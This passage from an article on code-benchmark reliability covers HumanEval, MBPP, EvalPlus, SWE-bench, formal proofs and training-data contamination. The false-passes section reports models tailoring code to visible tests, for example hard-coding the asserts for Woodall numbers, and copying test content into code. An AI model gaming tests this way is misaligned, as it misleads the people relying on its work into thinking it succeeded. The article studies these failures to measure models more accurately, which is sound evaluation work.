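or 2.3 points. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score, and the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from about 85% to 95%.

The interval estimates how the model would do on a much larger pool of similar problems, assuming that the 164 problems are a random draw from that pool (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). Some of the error arises because another draw might have been easier or harder, and some because the model might have answered the same problems differently. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Drawing more samples per problem reduces only the prediction noise. Few readers care only about these 164 problems, but those who do can ignore the data noise. OpenAI's staff did not draw the problems at random from a larger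 pool, so the interval is best read as a minimum margin of error.

Treating repeated attempts at the same task as separate tasks makes the standard error look much too small. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but counting the attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not eliminate variation between runs, even though the model should then always pick its most likely token. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times per setting, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The spread was no smaller at temperature 0, since rounding and the way servers group requests can still change a token, and one early change can lead an agent to take different steps. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In a simple true-or-false example,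 this removes the prediction noise but triples the data noise, because the model now always solves a problem it used to solve 60% of the time and never solves one it used to solve 40% of the time. Averaging over several samples per problem can reduce prediction noise, but not this added data noise.

The formula for the standard error also breaks down near the top of the scale, where the scores of leading models now cluster. A model that solves all 164 problems gets a standard error of zero, as if its true accuracy were certain to be 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested intervals based on this formula on simulated benchmarks where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and smaller benchmarks did worse. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older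 formula that stays between 0 and 100% and never has zero width. For a perfect HumanEval score, the Wilson interval runs from 97.7% to 100%. The choice of formula matters little in the middle of the scale on a benchmark of this size. Even for 148 correct answers (90.2%), the Wilson interval runs from 84.7% to 93.9%, while the simple formula gives 85.7% to 94.8%.

### Comparing two models on the same problems

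Suppose model A solves 148 HumanEval problems and model B solves 140, a gap of 4.9 percentage points. If we have only the two totals, combining the errors of the two scores gives a standard error of 3.6 points for the gap, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

But both models faced the same problems, and problems that both solved or both failed do not help to separate them. Say A solved ten problems that B missed, and B solved two that A missed. The standard error of the gap, calculated from the problem-by-problem differences, is only 2.1 points. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would turn up about 4% of the time, so A is probably better. If A had instead solved 18 problems that B missed, and B had solved 10 that A missed, the gap would still be 4.9 points, but the standard error would be 3.2, and chance would again be a plausible explanation.

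In general, the variance (the square of the standard error) of the gap is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov, measures how far the models succeed and fail on the same problems. It is usually positive because models tend to find the same problems hard, and comparing totals throws this information away. Wang worked out what this means for HumanEval with models that score around 50%. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a gap has to be about 11 points if we compare totals, and about 8 if we compare problem by problem. Averaging over many samples per problem as well brings it down to between 2 and 4.

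Developers often publish only total scores. Wang's rule of thumb for that case, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that with one sample per problem, the standard error of a paired gap is roughly that of a single model's score. At 90% on HumanEval, a gap of less than about 4.6 points, or seven or eight problems, is therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

A bigger benchmark would make smaller gaps between models detectable. Miller calculates that it takes about 1,000 questions to detect a true gap of 3 points four times out of five, even with no prediction noise. On the same assumptions, the smallest gap detectable with HumanEval's 164 problems is about 7 points. The full MBPP has close to 1,000 problems, but its usual test sets are only about half as large or smaller.

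The more pairs of models a leaderboard compares, the more gaps will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends the paired method to any number of models and finds that claims about rank need a correction for this. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied such a correction to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with thousands of questions, and three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. HumanEval is far smaller, so a gap of the same size is less likely to be significant there.

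Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k is a poor basis for ranking models. They ran eleven models 80 times on four sets of competition mathematics problems. On one set, the ranking by average accuracy stabilized after about 44 runs, while rankings by pass@k took about 70. On two others, the pass@k rankings often never stabilized. The comparison somewhat favors average accuracy, because both kinds of ranking were judged against one based on average accuracy, and pass@k can validly order models differently. Still, pass@1 averaged over several samples is the safer way to decide which of two models is right more often.

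## Wrong programs that pass, and how EvalPlus adds tests

Task 11 of MBPP asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. One of its three tests checks that `remove_Occ("hello", "l")` returns `"heo"`, and the other two use the strings `"abcda"` and `"PHP"`. No test string contains the character more than twice, so a function that deletes every occurrence also passes. Austin and colleagues read the solutions from their best model and found that all of them deleted every occurrence. Given the longer string `"hellolloll"`, these programs return `"heoo"` instead of the correct `"helollol"`.

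To estimate how common such false passes were, they wrote harder tests for 50 of the 500 test problems. The model had solved 33 of the 50 by the normal tests, meaning that at least one of its samples passed. On 29 of those 33, at least one sample also passed the harder tests. So for about 12% of the problems that counted as solved (4 out of 33), none of the model's samples passed the harder tests. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 33 problems, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 5% to 27%. The share of wrong programs among all passing samples may have been higher, since a problem still counted as solved if only one sample passed the harder tests.

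Some false passes come from copying the tests. One MBPP problem is to check whether a number is a Woodall number, meaning one of the form n × 2ⁿ − 1, such as 1, 7, 23 or 63. In the visible asserts, the correct output is `True` for 383 and `False` for 254 and 200. The model wrote a program that returns `True` for 383 and `False` for everything else, so it is wrong about every other Woodall number. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) found that newer models, when they could see the tests, also consistently adapted their code to them and sometimes copied test content into it.

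### How EvalPlus makes new tests

Writing harder tests by hand takes a lot of work, so Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to generate them. They used it on HumanEval first and called the result HumanEval+.

For each problem, EvalPlus first gives ChatGPT the reference solution and a few of the existing test inputs, and prompts it to generate new inputs that would exercise difficult cases. Three such prompts produced around 30 inputs per problem, called seeds. A language model is useful for this because some functions accept only inputs with a particular structure, such as palindromes, which a random generator would rarely produce.

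Getting thousands of inputs from ChatGPT would have been slow and expensive, so EvalPlus makes the rest by mutation. It picks an input at random, changes it slightly, adds the new version to the pool and repeats. The changes are type-aware, which means that they preserve the kind of data the function expects:

- A whole number goes up or down by 1.
- A string loses, repeats or changes a part.
- A list loses, repeats or gains an item, or one of its items changes according to its own type.

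The list `[4, 3, 2, 8]` could therefore become `[4, 3, 3, 8]` or `[4, 3, 2]`, but never a piece of text. Liu and colleagues aimed to generate 1,000 new inputs for each problem within an hour.

Some of these inputs make no sense for the function. The leap-year function, for example, has no obvious answer for the year −4. A correct program could fail on such an input just because it handles it differently from the reference solution. EvalPlus therefore filters these inputs out with contracts, which are asserts that a valid input must satisfy, such as `assert year > 0`. Liu and colleagues wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 problems.

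EvalPlus runs the reference solution on the remaining inputs to get the expected results, a method known as differential testing. The output of the model's program must match these results exactly, except that decimal numbers may differ by up to one millionth, unless the problem sets its own tolerance. On each test, the program may take up to four times as long as the reference solution, or 200 milliseconds if that is longer.

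ChatGPT therefore never supplies the right answer, and the results in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) support this choice. In that study, language models wrote complete test suites for HumanEval+ and MBPP+ problems, including the expected results. The solutions these suites accepted were almost always correct, but the suites accepted only 4% to 44% of the correct solutions. About seven in ten suites ran without trouble but contained wrong expected behaviour. Discarding any suite that rejected a solution already known to be correct helped a lot.

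### A set that loses its order

HumanEval problem 58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's solution had the same fault as this shorter version:

```python
def common(l1: list, l2: list):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line is already correct. It finds the shared elements, removes duplicates and sorts them. The last line then turns the sorted list back into a set, and Python sets have no guaranteed order.

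The program passes HumanEval's tests by luck. One test uses the lists `[4, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2, 4]`, for which the correct answer is `[2, 3, 4]`. In a set this small, the standard Python interpreter orders whole numbers by their remainder after division by 8, if no two remainders are the same, so 2, 3 and 4 come out in ascending order. HumanEval+ adds a test in which both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`. Because 8 has remainder 0, it comes first, and the program returns `[8, 1, 6]` instead of `[1, 6, 8]`.

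A person reading the tests might miss the gap, because the tests include unsorted lists with several shared elements. The fault shows only if the shared numbers are large enough to come out in the wrong order.

### What the extra tests changed in 2023

EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per HumanEval problem from 9.6 to 764.1, by Liu and colleagues' count. Their starting figure of 9.6 is higher than the 7.7 that Chen and colleagues reported, mainly because four problems try about 100 random inputs each, and Liu and colleagues counted every input as a test. Without those four problems, the original average is 7.3.

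Liu and colleagues then rescored 26 models, whose results are now of historical interest. These are four of the strongest, with one sample per problem and no random sampling:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Points lost | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 12.2 | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 9.8 | 13% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% | 8.6 | 12% |
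| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% | 4.2 | 6% |

GPT-4's drop amounts to 20 problems where its program passed HumanEval's tests but failed the larger suite. The models' outputs did not change, so the whole drop comes from the stricter scoring.

The EvalPlus paper's abstract reports reductions in pass@k of "up-to 19.3-28.9%". These are relative reductions, not percentage points, and each is the largest for any model at a particular value of k. The 28.9% is for pass@100, where the largest drops in the results table are only about 11 percentage points. For GPT-4 and ChatGPT, the paper's text gives relative reductions of 13.1% and 12.6%, slightly smaller than those calculated from its table.

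Liu and colleagues also emphasize that the ranking changed. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, did no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but beat it on HumanEval+. However, they led by only two and six problems, which could easily be chance on a benchmark of this size. The result also depends on the sampling method. With random sampling, Phind-CodeLlama was already ahead of ChatGPT on the original tests (71.6% against 69.4%), and WizardCoder-CodeLlama was behind on both versions. That comparison is itself flawed, because each open model ran at its best temperature and ChatGPT ran only at 0.8. Weak tests can distort a ranking, but these results provide little evidence that they did so here.

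### From 764 tests to 16

Many of the new tests are redundant, and running all of them takes time. EvalPlus therefore offers a smaller suite, HumanEval+ Mini. It selects the tests with a greedy set cover algorithm, aiming for a small set that still catches everything the full suite catches.

The leap-year function can illustrate this. Suppose there are four wrong versions of it and four tests, each named after the year it checks:

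| What the wrong version returns | 2023 | 2024 | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `year % 4 == 0` | | | Caught | |
| `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0` | | | | Caught |
| `year % 400 == 0` | | Caught | | |
| `True` | Caught | | Caught | |

The greedy method repeatedly picks the test that catches the most wrong versions not yet caught. It starts with 1900, which catches two, then adds 2000 and 2024, which catch one more each. The test for 2023 is no longer needed.

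This method requires a list of things the tests should catch or cover, which software testers can draw up in several ways. The most common is branch coverage, the share of the program's alternative paths that the tests run through. Another is mutation testing, which makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small deliberate fault, such as `<=` in place of `<`, and counts how many of these mutants the tests catch. (EvalPlus's input mutation is a different technique that changes the test inputs instead of the program.) Liu and colleagues added a third list, of wrong programs that other language models had written for the same problem.

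They tried the three separately and then together. When they scored a model, they left its own wrong programs out of the selection:

| Tests kept, in addition to HumanEval's own | Tests per problem | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 88.4% | 73.2% |
| Enough to keep the branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| Enough to catch the same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| Enough to catch other models' wrong programs | About 14 | 78.7% | 65.2% |
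| Enough for all three | About 16 | 78.0% | 65.2% |
| All of them | 764.1 | 76.2% | 63.4% |

The small suite has about 16 tests per problem and reproduces around 85% of the drop in GPT-4's score. Choosing tests by branch coverage alone reproduces only a fifth of the drop. This makes sense because a test can run a faulty line without producing a wrong result. ChatGPT's program for problem 58, for example, has no branches, so a single test is enough for full branch coverage.

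Other models' mistakes were by far the best guide to which tests mattered, even for a model whose own mistakes weren't used to select them, so different models must have made many of the same errors. But the small suite is therefore suited to the models of 2023 and might miss errors that newer models make.

### Eighteen wrong reference solutions

Differential testing works only if the reference solutions are right, so Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164. They compared the new versions with the originals and found that 18 of the originals, or 11%, were faulty. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

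Problem 124 asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. The original reference solution contains this condition for the months with 30 days:

```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition is true in any month when the day is above 30. The function therefore rejects 12-31-1999, which is a valid date. Brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` would fix it. None of HumanEval's own tests for the problem expose the fault.

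Mistakes like this had little effect on ordinary HumanEval scores, because most of its tests use hand-written expected values instead of running the reference solution. They would have affected EvalPlus scores much more, because EvalPlus uses the reference solution to compute the expected outputs. With the old solution, every correct program would have failed on the input 12-31-1999.

HumanEval+ did not take its expected outputs from HumanEval's faulty reference solutions, and the EvalPlus repository also describes its reference solutions as re-implemented. *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* (Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues, 2025) is therefore wrong about HumanEval+ when it says that the versions of HumanEval with more tests used the faulty originals. The paper introduces HumanEvalNext, a hand-corrected revision of HumanEval with more tests and harder tasks. Ten open code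 models scored on average 31.2% lower on it than on HumanEval, and 19.9% lower than on HumanEval+. Because the tasks are also harder, these drops do not measure how many false passes remained in HumanEval+.

### MBPP+ and the problems it removed

The EvalPlus team later did the same for MBPP. They started from the sanitized version, which Google's researchers had already checked by hand. They reviewed the problems again, kept 399 well-formed ones and fixed incorrect reference solutions, according to *Recent Releases of evalplus*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the project's release notes. The average number of tests per problem rose from 3.1 to 108.5.

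Some problems were still broken after two rounds of checking by hand. In April 2024, the EvalPlus project removed another 21, leaving 378, and told users to expect pass@1 to rise by about 4 percentage points. A rise of that size suggests that models had been failing almost all of the broken problems. A model that solved 70% of the 399 problems but none of the 21 broken ones would score 73.9% on the remaining 378. MBPP+ scores from before and after this change are not comparable, and a gap of 4 points between two published results may just reflect different versions of the benchmark.

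Two months later, the project corrected three more reference solutions. The release notes for HumanEval+ also list fixes to tests, contracts and reference solutions over several versions, including two repairs to problem 32, first to remove extreme inputs and then to fix the oracle. The project also lengthened the time limits so that correct programs would not fail on slow machines. Reports of HumanEval+ or MBPP+ scores should therefore include the version number.

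### What more tests cannot fix

A program has to pass every test, so adding a test can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse. Extra tests can therefore remove false passes, but they can also create false fails. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) examined both effects on 300 random programming problems, 257 of which received generated tests. The false-pass rate fell on 120 of these. On one problem, the new tests rejected 26 wrong programs and three others that had previously counted as correct. A manual check showed that those three were wrong too. On other problems, correct programs failed for bad reasons, such as running out of time on very large inputs.

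False fails caused by vague descriptions are harder to remove. If a docstring allows two readings, the reference solution follows one of them, and every new test input is another chance for a program that follows the other reading to fail. Contracts help only when the readings differ on which inputs are valid. In *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues adapted MBPP into MBUPP by rewriting unclear descriptions and judging each program against several sets of asserts.

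There is also a limit to how many false passes extra tests can remove. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, point out that automatically generated tests tend to resemble each other. If one misses a bug, the others are likely to miss it as well. Write ρ for the average correlation between tests, that is, how strongly they tend to catch or miss the same bugs together. By their approximation, n tests are then worth only about

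n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However large n becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ.

Suppose each test has a 5% chance of catching a bug. A hundred independent tests would catch it 99.4% of the time. If the correlation ρ between tests is 0.1, a hundred tests are worth about nine independent ones and catch the bug only 38% of the time. Using 764 tests raises this to 40%, and adding more of the same kind would barely raise it further. In the paper's experiments on contest problems, with an average of 37 wrong human submissions per problem, the share of wrong programs that random tests caught also levelled off below 100%.

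Variety among the tests matters more than their number. EvalPlus's seeds add some variety, but every mutated input comes from a seed or one of HumanEval's original inputs. All 764 tests could miss a bug that only a very different input would trigger.

### False passes in newer benchmarks

Wrong programs also pass newer benchmarks, including some that launched with far more tests than HumanEval. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, uses generated tests. Ma, Zhang and colleagues took model-written programs that had passed its tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with a large hidden test suite for each problem. LeetCode's tests revealed errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

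The tests in SWE-bench Verified come from the developers who fixed each problem in the original project. They wrote the tests to check their own fix, not every other possible fix. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task is to change how Django escapes special characters so that a browser will display them safely. One patch (a proposed change to the code) changes the escaping but omits a related change to the code that processes web addresses. It passes because the tests check only the escaped text.

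Researchers have adapted ideas from EvalPlus to strengthen these tests. *Probe to Generate* makes small edits to the correct patch that change what the program does, keeps the edited versions that still pass every test, and uses them to find what the tests miss. *SWE-ABS* (2026) first adds tests for code that the patch affects but the existing tests never run. It then creates plausible but wrong patches that pass the tests, and writes new tests to reject them. The idea also applies to SQL, where a query can be run on extra databases.

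The stronger SWE-ABS tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, according to the review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). Some of the rejected patches may be correct, however. Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that depended on details of the reference patch. The team revised or removed those tests but may have missed similar ones.

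*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reported an even higher figure. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of SWE-bench Verified by the normal tests. A language model then looked for inputs on which each passing patch behaved differently from the reference patch, and only 58.2% of the tasks still counted as solved. The paper describes the drop as 26.8% of the passing patches, but it is 26.8 percentage points, or about 31.5% of the passing patches. This is best read as an upper estimate of the errors found, because the audit counted any difference from the reference patch as an error. Two fixes can both satisfy a bug report and still differ on some input that the report doesn't mention.

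Some test suites let fewer wrong programs through. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) gives models a program with a bug and asks for a repair. LeetCode rejected only four (1.85%) of 216 submitted repairs that had passed the benchmark's own tests. The paper suggests that repairs are easier to test than code written from scratch, because the model starts from a program that is almost right and usually changes little. The four rejected repairs tended to change more code than necessary, which is consistent with this explanation.

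### Correct programs that fail

The same benchmarks also reject correct work. For example, one task in *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a set of software tasks in less common programming languages, asked for a function to accept a description stored as a binary, one of the language's two text formats. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three patches that did this and left the handling of the other format unchanged. All three failed because the tests also required the function to convert the other format to a binary, as the reference patch happened to do. After the researchers removed that requirement, all three passed.

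OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, reports an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, or 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, about 82, had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. Those 82 tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark, and the true share is probably higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to all 500 tasks, though, because one would expect broken tests to be more common among tasks that strong models keep failing.

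*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) measured how many failed patches such tests might have wrongly rejected. Two language-model judges flagged tasks whose tests required something a reasonable fix might not do. The researchers then relaxed that one requirement and regraded existing patches, and 72% of them now passed. Relaxing a test also lets some wrong patches through, so for comparison they relaxed a requirement on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 32% passed. The difference suggests that the tests had originally rejected many correct patches. However, patches for the same task tend to pass or fail together, so the figures are less certain than the number of patches implies.

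OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, as a replacement, but its July 2026 paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that advice. An automated pipeline with human supervision found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. Some tests enforced details that the task description never mentioned, and others checked too little. The engineers found weak test coverage in 9.4% of tasks, more than twice the pipeline's 4.1%. Scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, a score of 80% must include passes on some broken tasks.

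False passes raise a score and false fails lower it, so they may partly cancel out, but they do not affect all models equally. A model that has learned a particular project's conventions, or was trained on the reference patch, is more likely to pass an overly strict test than a model that solves the task differently.

### Proofs in place of tests

Several benchmarks now use formal proof to score short problems, many of them adapted from HumanEval or MBPP. The largest one compared in *P³* (2026) comes from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) and has 12,504 formal specifications. *AlgoVeri* (2026) explains that a specification describes a program's behaviour for all valid inputs. It replaces the oracle, so it still has to be correct.

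*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adapts 161 HumanEval problems for Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The model must first turn the problem's description into a formal specification and prove that this is equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In 2025, the best systems completed both stages for one of the 161 problems.

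A year later, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three coding agents on CLEVER in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, and the best completed 59 problems. Faults in the benchmark caused most of the remaining failures. Eighty of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and other faults made four problems impossible to complete. On 13 more, the description had a valid reading that differed from the reference, so a correct specification based on that reading could not pass. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. On problems with sound references and descriptions, the agents' success rates reached 96.2%.

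False passes are possible too. Any two specifications that no program could satisfy are logically equivalent, so two useless ones can count as a match. A specification can also be too loose. *VeriContest* (2026), a set of contest problems with formal specifications, includes LeetCode problem 34, which asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if it isn't there. The original specification did not rule out other negative numbers, so it accepted `[-9, -8]` as an answer. The researchers caught this by mutation testing. They made faulty versions of a correct program, collected the wrong outputs and checked whether the specification rejected them.

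SWE-Proof extends this approach to real software by giving all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified a formal specification. Proving everything about a large project would be impractical, so the specifications cover only the code that the fix changes, and the proofs assume certain properties of the functions that code calls. Ma, Mikek and colleagues tested those assumptions by running the functions on many inputs, and used language models to search for mistakes in the specifications. They acknowledge that these checks do not prove that the whole system is correct.

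They then used the specifications to find where Claude Opus 4.8 has difficulty. With a correct specification, it solved an average of 95.1% of the tasks, up from 85.0% without one. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, but the full specification still added 6.9 percentage points over that information alone. When the model had to write its own specification, it solved no more tasks than it did without one. In a separate test of specification writing, only 56% of the specifications passed an audit by other language models. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered only part of the fix requested in the bug report, so a program could satisfy it without fully fixing the bug.

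## Leaked problems, saturated scores and harder replacements

Better tests make a benchmark score more accurate, but even an accurate high score may be weak evidence of how well a model programs, for three common reasons. The problems may be easy. The training data may have contained the problems or their answers (contamination). Or the developers may have compared many versions of the model and released the one that scored best on the benchmark.

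In principle, new problems of the same kind and difficulty can help tell these apart:

| Reason for the high score | Score on new problems | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The problems are easy | Stays high | Most other capable models score high too |
| The problems leaked | Falls | The model can write out the benchmark's text, or does worse on problems published after its training data ends |
| Developers chose the model by this score | Falls a little | The versions they rejected do about as well on the new problems |

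Choosing the version of a model that scores highest on a benchmark can inflate the reported score, even if no version has seen the problems. If a team compares ten equally good versions, and chance moves each score independently with a standard error of two percentage points, the highest score will be about three points too high on average. The chosen version will, on average, do no better than the others on new problems.

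Real evidence is rarely this clear. Several of these reasons can apply at once, and new problems are usually harder than the old ones.

### How benchmark problems get into training data

When Austin and colleagues tested their models on MBPP in 2021, they searched the training data for lines from the MBPP solutions. They found more than half of the solution's lines for only 3.3% of the problems. MBPP was new at the time, so this overlap probably came from common lines of code or from solutions the crowd workers found online.

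MBPP and HumanEval have both been public since 2021. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand to avoid exercises with solutions on GitHub, but by 2024 GitHub held many copies of the problems. For *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024), Matton, Sherborne and colleagues searched public GitHub repositories for each of the 164 HumanEval prompts and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Many of the hits were exact duplicates from copies of the original dataset.

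Austin and colleagues got the 3.3% by checking one particular training set, while Matton and colleagues counted copies that a developer collecting code from GitHub could pick up. Developers can filter out such copies, but the usual filters look for matching text, so renaming a variable can get a copied solution past them. These filters can also flag very different tasks as copies, because descriptions such as "return true if string is float" and "return true if string is verb" look almost the same. Matton and colleagues cite a study that used code-plagiarism detectors and found 12.2% of HumanEval in The Pile and 18.9% in The Stack, two large public training datasets.

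Problems can also leak when researchers test a commercial model over the internet, because its developer may record their prompts and later train on them. Matton and colleagues gave one commercial system shortened HumanEval prompts that left the task ambiguous, and the output still matched the reference solution exactly. This is good evidence of memorization, but the system could equally have learned the solution from GitHub as from recorded prompts.

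Benchmark problems can also leak less directly, through synthetic training data, meaning examples written by another model. A typical pipeline collects programming prompts, has an existing model write solutions and tests, and keeps the solutions that pass. If that model has memorized HumanEval, it can write close variants of the problems, which a text filter will miss. Matton and colleagues used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to compare the prompts in two popular synthetic datasets with those in HumanEval and MBPP, and found many close matches. Some prompts in evol-instruct, a set of about 110,000 examples, described the same task as a HumanEval problem in different words.

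They then added evol-instruct to the training of Command R Refresh, a model from their company, Cohere. Its HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but its score on a new set of problems did not change. Leaked problems could explain why HumanEval improved most, but Matton and colleagues also offer a more innocent explanation. There are a limited number of short, self-contained exercises of the kind used in job interviews, and a large synthetic dataset may cover most of them without copying any.

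Their evidence for the third reason, selection, is weaker. They argue that choosing whichever version of a model scores best on HumanEval is like p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the most favourable one. But they had no access to the versions that developers rejected, so they could not measure how much selection had raised any score.

### Models that recite the benchmark

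The clearest evidence of contamination is a model that writes out test problems it was not given. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for this in four open base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. Each prompt contained three solved examples and one HumanEval problem. With the usual stopping rules switched off, the model kept writing after its answer. Another problem counted as leaked only if the model reproduced its whole prompt and whole reference solution, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization.

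ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, solved problem 66 and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order. It even reproduced a typing error in problem 67, "examble". Across all its outputs, it recited 158 of the 164 problems:

| Base model | Problems recited | HumanEval score | Score with recited problems marked wrong | Score on the other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
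| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 98.8% | 25.8% | About 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 76.4% | 67.8% | About 75% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 88.7% | 82.6% | About 89% |

The fourth column is the paper's Anti-Hack score, which is best read as a penalty because it counts every recited problem as one the model could not have solved by itself. ERNIE's 3.7% is the highest score possible for a model that recited 158 problems.

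The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows that the models did about as well on the problems they did not recite. Leakage may still have affected the scores. A model that has memorized 158 problems has very likely seen the other six, so they are not a fair sample of new problems. Recitation therefore proves that the problems were in the training data, but we can't use it to determine what the model would have scored without them.

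ERNIE scored 84.8% on HumanEval+, 15 points lower than on HumanEval, and MiMo's score dropped 14 points. Hy3 and DeepSeek, which recited far less, dropped 11 and 6 points. Memorized answers would explain this pattern, because EvalPlus's extra tests can expose the faults in OpenAI's original reference solutions, but four models are too few to establish this.

On MBPP, ERNIE recited 9.2% of the problems in full and the other three models almost none. But MBPP outputs were limited to 256 tokens, a quarter of the HumanEval limit, which left much less room for recitation. A model can also benefit from leaked problems without reciting them. Zhao et al. (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, trained DeepSeek-Coder on a quarter of the problems from two benchmarks, so they knew which ones had leaked. After training, the model solved one of these problems, from a version of MBPP, that it had previously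 failed, but it still failed another. In both cases, its code moved closer to the reference solution without necessarily copying it. Their detection method, a form of membership inference (estimating from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data), flagged both problems.

Newer benchmarks for agents also show signs of leakage, including leakage of hidden tests. One task in Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The hidden tests check vocal ranges that the instructions don't specify. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro was asked to list the task's instructions, it included all four ranges. The model could have guessed the usual ranges for a choir, so this case alone is weak evidence. But an automatic judge found hidden requirements in the model's lists for 34 of 66 tasks,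 compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Guessing could explain this difference only if it had improved a great deal between the two versions.

### New problems in the old format

Matton and colleagues also wrote the new problems on which Command R Refresh had not improved. Their set, LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems), contains 161 problems in the style of HumanEval, with a median of four tests each. All the writers had competitive programming experience. They could take ideas from textbooks that were not freely available online, but could not copy exercises, and each problem had to be one that a strong in-house model failed to solve. Reviewers rejected about a third of the suggestions for being unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous.

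All 28 models in the study scored lower on LBPP than on HumanEval or MBPP. These 2024 results are now history, but they show how hard it is to interpret such a drop:

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LBPP | Rank on HumanEval | Rank on LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92% | 74% | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 80% | 63% | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 78% | 64% | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82% | 67% | 49% | 6 | 6 |
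| Claude 3 Haiku | 77% | 64% | 34% | 8 | 14 |

The largest drop from HumanEval was 43 percentage points, reported in the paper as "43% worse". The problems were deliberately made harder, so a model with no contamination would also have scored lower.

Changes in the ranking are more informative. Mistral Large led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 4 points on HumanEval, which could be chance, but trailed it by 14 on LBPP, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Leaked problems or selection could explain this reversal by having raised Mistral Large's HumanEval score, but Claude being better at hard problems could also explain it. Testing the models on new problems as easy as HumanEval's could have separated these explanations. Across all the models, HumanEval and LBPP scores still correlated strongly, so HumanEval was a reasonable guide to broad differences in ability in 2024.

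Matton and colleagues released LBPP publicly so that others could inspect it, and accepted that it would probably leak as well.

### Where the scores stand in 2026

The best models now solve nearly all of HumanEval, even with EvalPlus's tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, tested four models, including Claude Opus 5.5. The two strongest solved about 96% of HumanEval+ with one attempt per problem. That leaves six or seven problems, too few to show much difference between models this strong.

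Results from three 2026 papers show how much lower open base models still score:

| Models | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
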